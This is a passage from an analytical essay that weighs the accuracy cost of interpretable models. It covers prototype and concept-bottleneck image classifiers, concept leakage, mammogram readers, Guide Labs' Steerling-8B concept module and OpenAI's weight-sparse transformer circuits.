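ProtoPNet improved accuracy on the two weakest networks and reduced it on the other four, by up to 3.5 points. The best single ProtoPNet reached 80.2%, 2.1 points below the best ordinary network's 82.3%. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, about as good as the best deep networks of the time on cropped photographs. But combining models usually helps black boxes too, and it gives a person three times as many prototypes to check. On uncropped photographs, a combination of three ProtoPNets reached 80.8%, while the best competing network reached 86.5%.

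Newer designs have removed this loss in some comparisons. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) gives each class five fixed slots that compete for each region of the image, a design meant to make different slots settle on different parts. The classifier was 85.6% accurate on the birds, against 84.2% for the black box with the same base network. Across nine base networks and five datasets, it matched or beat the black box in 39 of 45 comparisons and never trailed it by more than one percentage point.

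But some of those black boxes look weak. A ResNet-50 classified only 72.6% of the birds correctly, although Chen and colleagues had reached 82.3% with the smaller ResNet-34 on cropped photographs. The largest of three versions of another network, ConvNeXt, did worse than the smallest. The shared training settings may have suited OPAL better than the black boxes. OPAL's largest gains, of 8 to 12 points, were on birds and cars, over black boxes that were only about 72 to 82% accurate.

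Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, reached a much higher accuracy on the same birds, 91.9%, with a part-based classifier built on a large pretrained network. They designed the classifier to fix a problem with prototype networks that doesn't show up in raw accuracy figures.

### Evidence from outside the part

Prototype networks compare pieces of photographs using lists of numbers computed by a neural network. Two pieces can have similar numbers without looking alike to a person, and the display doesn't show whether they match in colour, shape or texture. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) made this objection to ProtoPNet and also showed that the highlighted region may not be what the network uses.

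Chen and colleagues had a partial answer. The pieces of photographs closest to a given prototype generally showed the same thing, such as all heads of black-footed albatrosses for one prototype and yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers for another. This suggests that the learned similarity often agrees with human judgement, but it doesn't establish where in the image the numbers came from.

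The origin of the numbers matters because a cell in the feature map can contain information from other parts of the photograph. In a vision transformer, the type of network behind many recent classifiers, an operation called attention can pass information between any two patches of the image. After a few layers, the numbers stored at the bird's head may also contain information about its wings and the branch it is sitting on. Older convolutional networks have a similar problem, because each cell of their final grid can depend on most of the image.

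Tomczyk and colleagues measured how much part-based transformers rely on information from outside each part. They passed each part through the network by itself, so that the numbers computed for it could depend only on its own pixels. They then retrained the last layers so that each design could adapt.

| Classifier | Normal accuracy on birds | Parts processed alone | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
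| ProtoPNet (transformer version) | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |

A network's accuracy is likely to drop when it suddenly receives inputs unlike its training data, so the last column is the fairer test. There, PDiscoFormer recovers most of its accuracy, but the three prototype networks don't.

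In a second test, the researchers left the networks unchanged and covered a part of the photograph with a plain colour, blur or noise. The part-based classifiers they tested still attributed 62 to 108% of the original evidence to the covered part. An explanation such as "the head looks like a woodpecker's head" would often have been nearly the same with the head erased. Although these explanations are part of the calculation, they misdescribe it, because the score attributed to the head comes largely from elsewhere.

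Tomczyk and colleagues' own classifier, IsoPartFormer, prevents this by construction. It divides the bird into six parts and processes each one separately. It also processes each of the 15 pairs of parts, because some evidence, such as a contrast between head and back, involves two parts. The score for a species is exactly the sum of these 21 terms. The contribution assigned to a part had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effect of removing it, where 1 would be perfect. No competitor scored above 0.34.

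Keeping the parts separate lowers accuracy a little. With the larger of two base networks, the same model is 92.6% accurate on birds when all parts can exchange information and 91.9% when they can't. The loss is 3.1 points on aircraft and 1.7 on cars. These losses are measured against an unrestricted version of the same design, not against the best possible black box. On a 50-class selection from ImageNet, a large general photograph collection, IsoPartFormer was 97.7% accurate, compared with 98.7% for the best of the older part-based classifiers, which could also use the background.

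### Naming concepts

A concept bottleneck model describes in words the features it uses, whereas a stored photograph of a head leaves the viewer to decide what the match consists of. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a design in which the prediction is f(g(x)). The network g turns the image x into a list of concept scores, and f computes the answer from those scores alone. For birds, g scores 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and f computes a weighted sum of those scores for each species.

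A user can also change a score, and a prototype network has no comparable control. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can correct the score and f will recompute the answer.

Koh and colleagues trained g and f in three ways. In the first, they trained the two separately, with f learning from the true concepts. In the second, they trained g on the concepts and then fit f to its scores. In the third, they trained both together, so that errors in the final answer also changed the concept scores. They compared the results with those of a standard network that was not trained to predict concepts.

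| | Birds, accuracy | Knee X-rays, typical error in grade |
|---|---|---|
| Trained separately | 76.0% | 0.435 |
| Concepts first | 75.7% | 0.418 |
| Trained together | 80.1% | 0.418 |
| Standard network | 82.5% | 0.441 |

On birds, the bottleneck model was 2.4 to 6.8 points less accurate than the black box, depending on how it was trained. On X-rays, graded for arthritis on a four-level scale, it was slightly more accurate. It also needed far fewer training images to reach the same error, as one would expect if restricting the model reduces estimation error.

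The tasks differ because radiologists assign the arthritis grade by looking at narrowed joints, bone spurs and similar findings, and the ten concepts are those findings, so they contain nearly everything that determines the label. The 112 bird attributes were not meant to define a species. The X-ray result is the closest parallel in images to recidivism prediction, because doctors had already worked out which intermediate quantities matter. Even so, f was a small neural network on the X-rays, so a person could read the ten findings but could not simply add them up to get the grade.

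### What a concept score can hide

Concept scores are graded rather than yes or no. A network might score "curved beak" at 0.81 for one species and 0.84 for another, and f can learn to tell the species apart by that difference, although a reader would take both scores to mean "yes". Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) showed that graded scores can carry information about the answer that yes-or-no concepts would not. Researchers call this concept leakage.

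Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, tested how accurately classifiers could identify birds using only the attributes a human annotator had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier was 37.5% accurate, while reported accuracies for common concept bottleneck models exceed 70%. The 37.5% figure isn't a strict ceiling on what a bottleneck model can achieve, because the labels came from one online worker per photograph and contain mistakes, and a network may detect shades of difference that a yes-or-no label leaves out. Even so, the gap of more than 30 percentage points is large and needs explaining.

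The training labels are part of the explanation. Koh and colleagues had reduced noise in the labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label, including one whose wings are out of view. These species-wide labels match what annotators recorded for the individual photograph only about 82% of the time, but the bottleneck models that Saralajew and colleagues trained matched the species-wide labels about 95% of the time. A network can only do that by recognising the species, or something close to it, and reporting the attributes such a bird usually has, which is the reverse of the reasoning it displays.

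To find where the extra information enters, the researchers restricted how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on.

| Region behind each concept score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

With 33-pixel patches, species accuracy fell close to what the true attributes support. Some of that drop is a real loss, since small patches can't capture a shape or a pattern, and the networks also differ in more than patch size. Even these local scores often came from the wrong place. Scores for head features peaked near the head in 80% of cases, but scores for body features peaked near the body in only 18%. The head identifies the species best, so the network used it to infer features of the rest of the bird.

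Concept embedding models, a popular extension, go further and pass a list of numbers for each concept to the final step, alongside the score that the user sees. These numbers create a residual channel, an unlabeled path that lets information bypass the named concepts. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part a concept referred to, the concept's score fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than when they blurred a random area. The predicted species still changed in 19.4% of those cases, with almost no change in the scores a user would see.

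Defenders reply that some leakage is useful. If the list of concepts is incomplete, as it is for birds, a model that used only the list would be needlessly inaccurate. Saralajew and colleagues accept this and ask only that developers find out where the extra accuracy comes from before they credit it to the concepts. That is reasonable for a bird guide, but in a high-stakes setting the user needs to know whether a particular decision came from the listed concepts, and an audit of average accuracy can't show that.

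### Larger tasks

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so newer systems use a language model to propose concepts and a network trained on captioned images to score them. This makes concept bottlenecks practical for many more classes, but Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a serious flaw in many of these systems. The flawed systems compute the concept scores as a weighted sum of the image network's features x, written Ax, and the answer as a weighted sum of those scores, B(Ax). This is equivalent to a single weighted sum, (BA)x. With enough concepts, the second step can undo the first, so the concepts don't restrict the answer.

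Tapli and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing the concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law. Accuracy on a 100-class portion of ImageNet stayed above 85%. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concepts contributed to the classification. To fix this, they put a non-linear operation between the two steps and train the bottleneck to imitate a black box so that it loses less accuracy.

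When the concepts do restrict the answer, the results depend on how many concepts a prediction may use. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compared several designs with the number of effective concepts held to about 30, and the standard black box was the most accurate on every dataset. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a concept model that was more accurate than a black box, with 89.1% on birds and 89.2% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The black box was a linear probe, which is a weighted sum taken directly over the features of an existing network. This is a fairly modest black box, since most of the network stays unchanged.

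Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, reversed the procedure by taking the concepts from the network and naming them last. They started with thousands of unnamed patterns that a separate program had found in an image network's features. They built a small set from these by adding one pattern at a time, each chosen to correct the remaining disagreements with a black box. Across six image datasets and two text datasets, the resulting sets were close to the black box in accuracy. An automated system can propose a name for each of a few dozen patterns by editing images and seeing which patterns respond, and the researchers recommend that a person check the names.

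With this method, the model does compute the weighted sum over patterns, but each name is a guess about a pattern that nobody designed. Stammer and colleagues add that even a correctly named pattern may affect the prediction for a bad reason, such as an accidental association in the training data.

These bottlenecks match or nearly match the accuracy of black boxes on datasets with 7 to about 200 classes. The full ImageNet dataset has 1,000, and a general-purpose vision system has no fixed list of classes. More classes require more concepts, which give a person more to read and make it harder to tell whether the concepts restrict the model at all.

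### Mammograms

Reading mammograms is a harder test than grading knees, because no agreed list of findings is enough to tell whether a woman has cancer or will develop it. Rudin's group has built two systems to read mammograms.

IAIA-BL is a prototype network that compares the edge of a lump with the edges of lumps in stored cases. Radiologists judge lumps in a similar way, and find a spiky edge more worrying than a smooth one. The system shows which stored cases the lump resembles, scores each type of edge, and computes the risk of malignancy from those scores.

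AsymMirai is a simplified version of Mirai, a black box that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years. AsymMirai compares the left and right breast region by region and marks where they differ most. Radiologists also look for these differences.

In both systems, a deep network still produces the numbers being compared. The radiologist can see which tissue raised the score, and can disagree if it is a harmless scar, but she can't see what the network measured about that tissue. The tests on birds showed that the numbers for a region can also reflect other parts of the image, even when the kind of comparison is familiar.

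Rudin and colleagues say that some outputs, such as "there is no lesion in this mammogram", hardly need an explanation, provided that the model is completely reliable. Their claim depends heavily on that condition, because a system that overlooks a tumour produces the same output, and a display of matching parts cannot show a lump the network never picked out.

### Can people use the displays?

A transparent display is worth its drawbacks only if it helps people judge predictions better. But according to Tomczyk and colleagues, fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people.

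They ran their own small pilot study with 33 participants. The participants saw explanations from four systems, including Grad-CAM, a saliency method that needs no special network. They chose a bird's true species from four candidates and tried to predict the model's answer.

| Explanation | Chose the true species | Same, when the model was right | Predicted the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
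| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 57.1% | 51.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 49.0% | 38.4% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 54.0% | 46.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% |

Guessing among four species gives an accuracy of 25%. IsoPartFormer did best on every measure, but the researchers report a significant difference only between it and PDiscoFormer. ProtoViT, a prototype network, was no better than Grad-CAM at helping people find the true species. Even when the model had the right answer, people with the best display missed it more than 40% of the time. Participants were somewhat more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and the difference was largest with IsoPartFormer. This is encouraging, because the person checking a high-stakes system has to notice its mistakes. But most people are unfamiliar with bird species, and radiologists might do much better with mammograms.

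The evidence for concept displays is thinner in one respect, because Koh and colleagues only simulated the expert who corrects the concept scores. Putting in the true concept labels raised accuracy well above that of the standard network, but a real expert would correct only the errors she noticed. Saralajew and colleagues also point out that correcting the score for "curved beak" may push the answer in a direction the expert didn't intend, if that score has come to stand for the species as a whole and f has learned to treat it that way.

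### How far Rudin's claim holds

In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues wrote that even on the most challenging vision benchmarks, many techniques "do not sacrifice accuracy but gain substantial interpretability". Their references include ProtoPNet and Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck models. The claim was too strong for those two, because each was at least two percentage points less accurate at classifying birds than the best black box in the same study, and neither paper's main tests used the hardest benchmarks.

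The claim that interpretable image classifiers can match the accuracy of black boxes is closer to the truth now. When a task has a fixed list of classes and the object has recognisable parts, a classifier can break its score down into the actual contributions of those parts and lose only one to three points of accuracy. It may lose nothing when experts already define the answer through a short list of findings. On broader tasks, most of the interpretable systems that match black boxes either use concepts that are unnamed at first or are compared with modest black boxes.

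How much of an image classifier a person can read has changed less. The same survey distinguishes fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can understand, from partially interpretable ones, and describes the first kind as generally preferable for tabular data. The CORELS list is fully interpretable, since anyone can work through it by hand. Every image classifier described here is partially interpretable at best. A person can add up IsoPartFormer's 21 terms, but each part goes through 40 layers of a transformer before it yields a number, so only the model's last step is transparent.

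A transparent last step is still useful. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on the image, which indicated the type of machine, not the condition of the patient's lungs. A classifier that accurately showed how much each region added to its score would have revealed the problem, because the printed label would have received points. This would help much less if the network used the right patch of lung but misclassified it.

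## What does it cost to build a language model people can read?

Two recent projects built language models to very different definitions of interpretability, despite Rudin's complaint that nobody knows what the term means for such models. The company Guide Labs wanted to break down each word its model writes into contributions from topics a person can name, and it reports only a small loss of performance. A team at OpenAI wanted a network with so few connections that a person could trace the ones behind a given behaviour. The team found that its models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones.

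Text classifiers are an easier case because they choose from a fixed set of answers. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues had ChatGPT define concepts for tasks such as judging reviews and sorting news stories by topic. A short list of concepts can cover such a task. A model that writes about any subject chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens (words and fragments of words) at every step and needs many more concepts.

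### Splitting the hidden state

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Most of the model is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models. For each position in a text, the transformer produces a long list of numbers called the hidden state, h. Each token has its own list of numbers, W. To score a candidate token, the model multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of W and adds up the products. The token with the highest score is the most likely to appear.

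Steerling-8B adds a module between the hidden state and the scores. The module splits h into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

Each known concept has a name, a description and its own list of numbers, K. The module estimates how strongly each concept is present as a number, k, from 0 to 1, multiplies K by k, and adds up the results. It does the same for the unknown concepts, which are unnamed and which the model learns on its own during training. The residual is what remains of h after the module subtracts both sums.

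Because scoring involves only multiplication and addition, the split carries over to the score of every token:

score = Σ k (K · W) + Σ u (U · W) + residual · W

Here u and U are the strengths and lists of the unknown concepts. Suppose the model is about to write "Penguin" and the concept of publishing has a strength of 0.9. If the product of that concept's list and the token's list is 4, publishing adds 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points to the score of "Penguin". In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts can be active at a position, so a reader has up to 160 contributions and a residual to examine.

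The named concepts come from a labelling system called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with 14 million different tags, which Guide Labs grouped into about 33,000 concepts. The concepts range from broad themes to narrow technical topics, and some describe tone or demographic groups. A smaller model then labelled the entire training text, more than a trillion tokens, passage by passage.

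These labels show that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which token. The training method handles this by computing the probability that the concept appears at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

If a concept has strengths of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 at three tokens, the result is about 0.84. Training pushes this number towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't. Other penalties push the unknown concepts to account for the rest of h without duplicating the known ones. The training program also sometimes removes the residual at random, which discourages the model from depending on it.

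### An exact sum with approximate names

The three parts always add up to h because the residual is defined as h minus the other two. If one replaced every K with random numbers, the residual would change but the sum would still be exact. Because the sum is exact, the finished model also gives the same scores as it would if nobody had split h. How much a reader can learn from the split therefore depends on whether the names are right and how much the named concepts contribute.

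Guide Labs had people check the concepts and their names. For 100 of the concepts, nine annotators saw only the words that were unusually common in passages with that label. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their ratings and called 17% incoherent or noisy. Eight annotators then rated possible names for some of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Names from Atlas averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50. This suggests the Atlas names are about as good as human ones, but these tests covered the labelled text, not what the model does with the concepts.

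To test the model itself, Guide Labs took the tokens that each concept promotes most and had another language model rate how well they fit the concept's name. The average score was 3.77 out of 5, which means the tokens mostly matched the name, with some noise.

An experiment with a smaller model shows why the match between concepts and their names needs separate testing. To keep the two tied together, Guide Labs fed the correct labels into the output step half of the time in place of the model's own estimates. When it phased this out early in training, the model did just as well on language tasks, but the score for how well concepts matched their names stalled near 2.6 instead of reaching about 3.7. Image classifiers similarly stayed accurate with concepts named after random letters.

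In a forum thread about the release of *Steerling-8B*, one commenter suspected that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. Part of this objection fails because removing a concept's contribution from the final sum changes the score by exactly that amount. But a concept labelled "sports" may also carry information about gender, to use an example from Madsen and colleagues, and a reader would then misunderstand a contribution that is numerically correct. Image classifiers have the same problem, known as concept leakage.

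Researchers can also add a concept's list of numbers to the hidden states in the middle of the network and see whether the text changes to match. This worked poorly after the main training run: about a third of the concepts tested never became active, however strongly the researchers added them. Guide Labs then trained the model specifically to respond to these additions. On a scale from 0 to 2, the score for the intended concept's presence in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and the score for fluency rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Asking for the concept in the prompt had earlier scored 0.91 for presence and 1.59 for fluency.

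### How much of the output the concepts explain

After the last stage of its base training, 0.876 of the output's magnitude came through the concept module. An earlier figure, in Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the model's release in February, was over 84%. It is tempting to conclude that named concepts explain seven eighths of what the model writes, but the calculation doesn't support that:

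share = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

The vertical bars mean that the formula ignores whether a contribution is positive or negative. Suppose the known concepts add 5 points to a token's score, the unknown concepts subtract 4 and the residual adds 1.3. The concepts' share is (5 + 4)/(5 + 4 + 1.3), or 0.87. But the final score is 5 − 4 + 1.3, or 2.3 points, and the residual is more than half of that.

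The share also counts the unknown concepts, which outnumber the named ones by three to one. Researchers could study an unknown concept and propose a name for it, as they have done with patterns in image networks, but until then a reader learns no more from its contribution than from the residual.

Removing the residual made the model clearly worse in a trial with models of about 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers trained one version without it, so everything had to pass through the concepts and the share was 1 by construction. That version scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible of four continuations, while the version with a residual scored about 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over chance. Guide Labs kept the residual, partly because nobody knew how this loss would change in a larger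 model.

In February, Guide Labs reported the more favourable result that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several tests. The two findings are compatible because the finished model was trained with the residual present most of the time. If the second result holds more widely, a user who needed a stricter guarantee could switch the residual off and accept slightly worse answers, although the model would still contain the unnamed concepts.

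The concept module makes up about 4% of the parameters. The transformer that produces h contains nearly all the rest, and it is no easier for a person to follow than an ordinary transformer. Madsen and colleagues write that they don't claim the entire model is understandable to humans.

The breakdown is also better suited to showing what a word is about than why the model arrived at it. When a model answers an arithmetic problem with "48", a concept such as "arithmetic word problems" presumably raises the score of every plausible number. The reason the model scored 48 above 46 probably lies in the unnamed parts of the breakdown or in the transformer's earlier computation.

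According to the announcement, the system can also trace output to training data. In practice, it searches for training passages that a separate model rates as similar to the output. Madsen and colleagues say this doesn't establish that those passages influenced the output.

### The loss at equal compute

The fairest way to measure how much interpretability reduces a model's accuracy is to train two versions that differ only in whether they have the concept module. Guide Labs did this for two kinds of language model. Autoregressive models, the usual kind, predict the next token from the ones before it. Diffusion models, like Steerling-8B, learn to fill in blanks and can fill several in any order. Guide Labs trained the resulting four families of models at four compute budgets each. At every budget, it tried several model sizes and estimated the lowest achievable loss, a measure of how badly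 a model predicts unseen text.

They then fitted a curve in which the loss is proportional to compute raised to a small negative power.

| Family | Exponent for loss | Effect of ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | loss falls 13% |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | loss falls 15% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | loss falls 11% |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | loss falls 15% |

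Madsen and colleagues attribute the interpretable models' steeper slopes in the table to the set-up. They don't believe that these models improve faster and will eventually overtake the others, as the table would suggest if read literally. Every model had the same list of 33,000 concepts, whatever its size. In the smallest models, the concept module made up 89% of the parameters, which hurt their performance and made the later improvement look steeper.

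They conclude that interpretability imposes a small, fixed offset and "not a scaling tax". But the exponents measure only how quickly the loss falls. One model could improve at the same rate as another and still be worse at every budget, so the size of the gap matters too.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* plots the losses at each compute budget without giving the numbers, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. For diffusion models with concepts, the fitted line gives a loss of 2.25 at 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations, the compute used to train Steerling-8B. Extending the line back to 10²⁰ operations gives about 3.6. Plots in an earlier version of the paper suggest a loss of about 3.4 for ordinary diffusion models at that budget. For autoregressive models, the plot's loss scale is also about 0.2 higher for the versions with concepts, even though those versions had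 larger budgets.

A gap of 0.2 means that the model assigns the correct token a probability about 18% lower on average. At the fitted slope, a diffusion model with concepts would need about two and a half times as much compute to close it. Interpretable models in Broward County had no such gap to close, but the extra compute is modest compared with the tenfold differences between generations of language models.

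The gap may well shrink in larger models, since the concept module takes up a smaller share of the total, but the evidence is indirect. Madsen and colleagues describe the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets they list span a factor of about 50, and the versions with and without concepts overlap only between 10¹⁹ and about 10²⁰ operations. Steerling-8B used nearly 250 times the compute of the largest test model with concepts, and Guide Labs didn't train a matching model without concepts. The best of their fitted curves predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and its actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72.

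Madsen and colleagues report from the same experiments that models become easier to understand as they grow. All four of their measures improved with compute, but two are penalties that training minimises directly, so their improvement is unsurprising. The other two are the share of output that passes through the concept module and the match between concepts and names. For Steerling-8B, both were somewhat lower than the curves fitted to compute had predicted, at 0.876 instead of 0.915 and 3.77 instead of 3.87. More scale seems to help, but these results aren't evidence that it will make the names precise or eliminate the residual.

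### Comparing the full-size model with others

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Its average score on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics was within about 10% of theirs. The table also gives the average without GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the average on six tests after each developer had trained its model to follow instructions.

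| Model | Seven tests | Without GSM8K | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B beats the two oldest models and trails the others by 8 to 16 points. Its lead over those two depends entirely on GSM8K, a set of math problems, of which it solved 44% and they solved 13% and 17%. Guide Labs had included mathematical text in the last stage of training, which is a legitimate way to improve a model but has nothing to do with interpretability. The instruction-trained version, the one people would use, scored about 26% below the average of its peers.

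The concepts explain at most part of the gap. The other models had more compute and different training data. Guide Labs also found mistakes in its own main training run, which included little mathematics or code and hid too much of the text from the model in the later stages. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell during the second half of training and recovered by 17 points after the researchers corrected the schedule for hiding text. Diffusion can't explain the whole gap either, because LLaDA, the only other diffusion model in the table, scored ten points more than Steerling-8B before instruction training.

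This comparison therefore shows that a model with a concept module can be useful, but not how much accuracy the model loses by having one. The small paired experiments are better evidence on that, although only Guide Labs has run them. For the table above, Guide Labs tested Steerling-8B itself and took the other models' scores from published sources. The standard for measuring the accuracy lost to interpretability is the best model of any kind, and Steerling-8B's shortfall against that standard is much larger. The six peers are small models released between 2023 and early 2025, and none is close to the strongest systems of 2026.

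### Removing almost every connection

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the inside of the network readable as well. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron (a unit that computes one number) connects to thousands of others, and a single concept may be spread over many neurons that also serve other purposes. One suspected reason is that the network represents more concepts than its hidden states have entries. If each neuron can have only a few connections, spreading a concept out uses up scarce connections, so training favors giving each concept its own place.

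The OpenAI researchers trained transformers on computer-generated Python code. After every training step, the program kept the largest weights (connection strengths) in each part of the network and set all others to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then gradually kept fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. The researchers also allowed only about a quarter of the neurons to be active at once.

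They then wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they used a search program to look for the smallest circuit (a group of neurons and other units, with the connections between them) that could still do it. The program froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, so that those parts could no longer respond to the input. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

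Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit for a task, performance on that task collapsed, which confirms that the full model relies on the circuit.

### Two circuits

The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. Suppose the model has read `print("hello` and has to choose the closing mark.

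1. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, the model's last position looks back through the text for the place where the first neuron was active.
3. It copies the value of the second neuron from that place. The value is positive here, which raises the score of a double quotation mark.

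A programmer could have written this procedure. Anyone can check each step by changing the opening mark and watching the numbers change. This task uses nine of the 41 connections between the four main components and the rest of the network, so those components may be used for other tasks too. Only some of the units in the circuit had the same meaning throughout the training data.

A second circuit decides whether to end a list with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another list. The obvious way is to count opening brackets. The model does something slightly different:

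1. It marks every opening bracket in the text.
2. It averages these marks over all the tokens so far.
3. If the average is above a threshold, it writes two closing brackets, and otherwise one.

Using an average instead of a count is a flaw that leads to predictable mistakes. With a threshold of 0.075, for example, the model correctly classifies a 20-token simple list with one opening bracket, which has an average of 0.05, and a 20-token nested list with two, which has an average of 0.10. If the nested list is 40 tokens long, its average drops to 0.05 and the model should mistake it for a simple list. A stray opening bracket in a comment before a simple list should cause the opposite mistake.

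Gao and colleagues tested both predictions on the complete model, and it failed as predicted both times. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake with long lists. A person who has read the CORELS list can say in advance which cases it will get wrong, including cases nobody has tested. Among the language models discussed here, Gao and colleagues' model comes closest to allowing this.

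The method has produced few such results so far. The researchers studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They could only partly explain the third, which tracks the type of a variable. Their description of the bracket circuit also leaves out some parts that seemed redundant, which contain more than 1,200 connections.

They also acknowledge that the circuits don't fully pass a stricter test of faithfulness. The test replaces a unit's value with any other value that should mean the same thing according to the explanation, and checks that the model's behaviour stays the same. Some units carry information in exactly how active they are, which a description such as "detects a quotation mark" misses.

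### Why sparse models are so expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and use as ordinary models of comparable ability, even though a network with only one weight in 1,000 might be expected to run 1,000 times faster.

Part of the reason is that modern AI chips get most of their speed from circuits that multiply large, solid blocks of numbers. When the few remaining weights are scattered across a matrix, the chip either multiplies mostly zeros or falls back on its general-purpose circuits. On the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, the specialised circuits can perform about 989 trillion operations per second and the general-purpose ones about 60 trillion. A chip designed for sparse networks would help, but the wiring needed to connect any number to any other would leave less room for arithmetic circuits.

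Training adds a second problem, because a weight that is zero now may become useful later. The program therefore has to keep calculating how every missing connection would change the result, even though the final network is sparse.

Better software could reduce the cost, and the researchers list several ideas, but they don't expect the cost to disappear. They judge such models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They also had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Steerling-8B has hundreds of times as many parameters.

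Up to that point, making a network wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved its predictions of code and made its circuits smaller. At a fixed width, removing more weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger network reduces this trade-off but requires more compute.

Small circuits may not exist for complicated tasks. A person could write down a short solution for matching quotation marks, but there may not be one for summarising a contract or planning a series of actions. Gao and colleagues expect their method to produce very large circuits for complex behaviour, which people might need other AI systems to interpret. They also say that capable models may do such tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, even unlimited compute wouldn't produce a readable model, because a complete list of connections is of little use if it runs to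 millions of entries.

For this reason they suggest using sparse models mainly to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with translators between them at each layer. When they changed the value for the type of quotation mark in the sparse network and translated the change across, the ordinary network also shifted towards the other mark. This method might one day help to study a narrow but important behaviour such as deception, but the system in use would still be a black box with a separate model to explain it.

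### What the price buys

The concept module takes perhaps two and a half times as much compute to reach the same loss, at least in small models, while sparsity takes 100 to 1,000 times as much.

"No cost" also refers to different comparisons. Guide Labs held compute roughly fixed and found a slightly worse model. The OpenAI team compared models that predicted code equally well, so the interpretable model's disadvantage appears only as extra compute. A developer with a fixed budget would instead get a much less capable model. Cutting compute to a hundredth raises the loss by about a third on Guide Labs' curve for ordinary autoregressive models, though that curve is only a rough guide for code.

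The concept module carries a small penalty largely because it restricts the model so little. The transformer can compute h in any way, and whatever the named concepts don't capture can pass through the unnamed ones or the residual. When Guide Labs closed just one of those routes in its small models, the penalty rose sharply. Sparsity is informative because it constrains every step of the computation, but the same constraint makes its penalty large.

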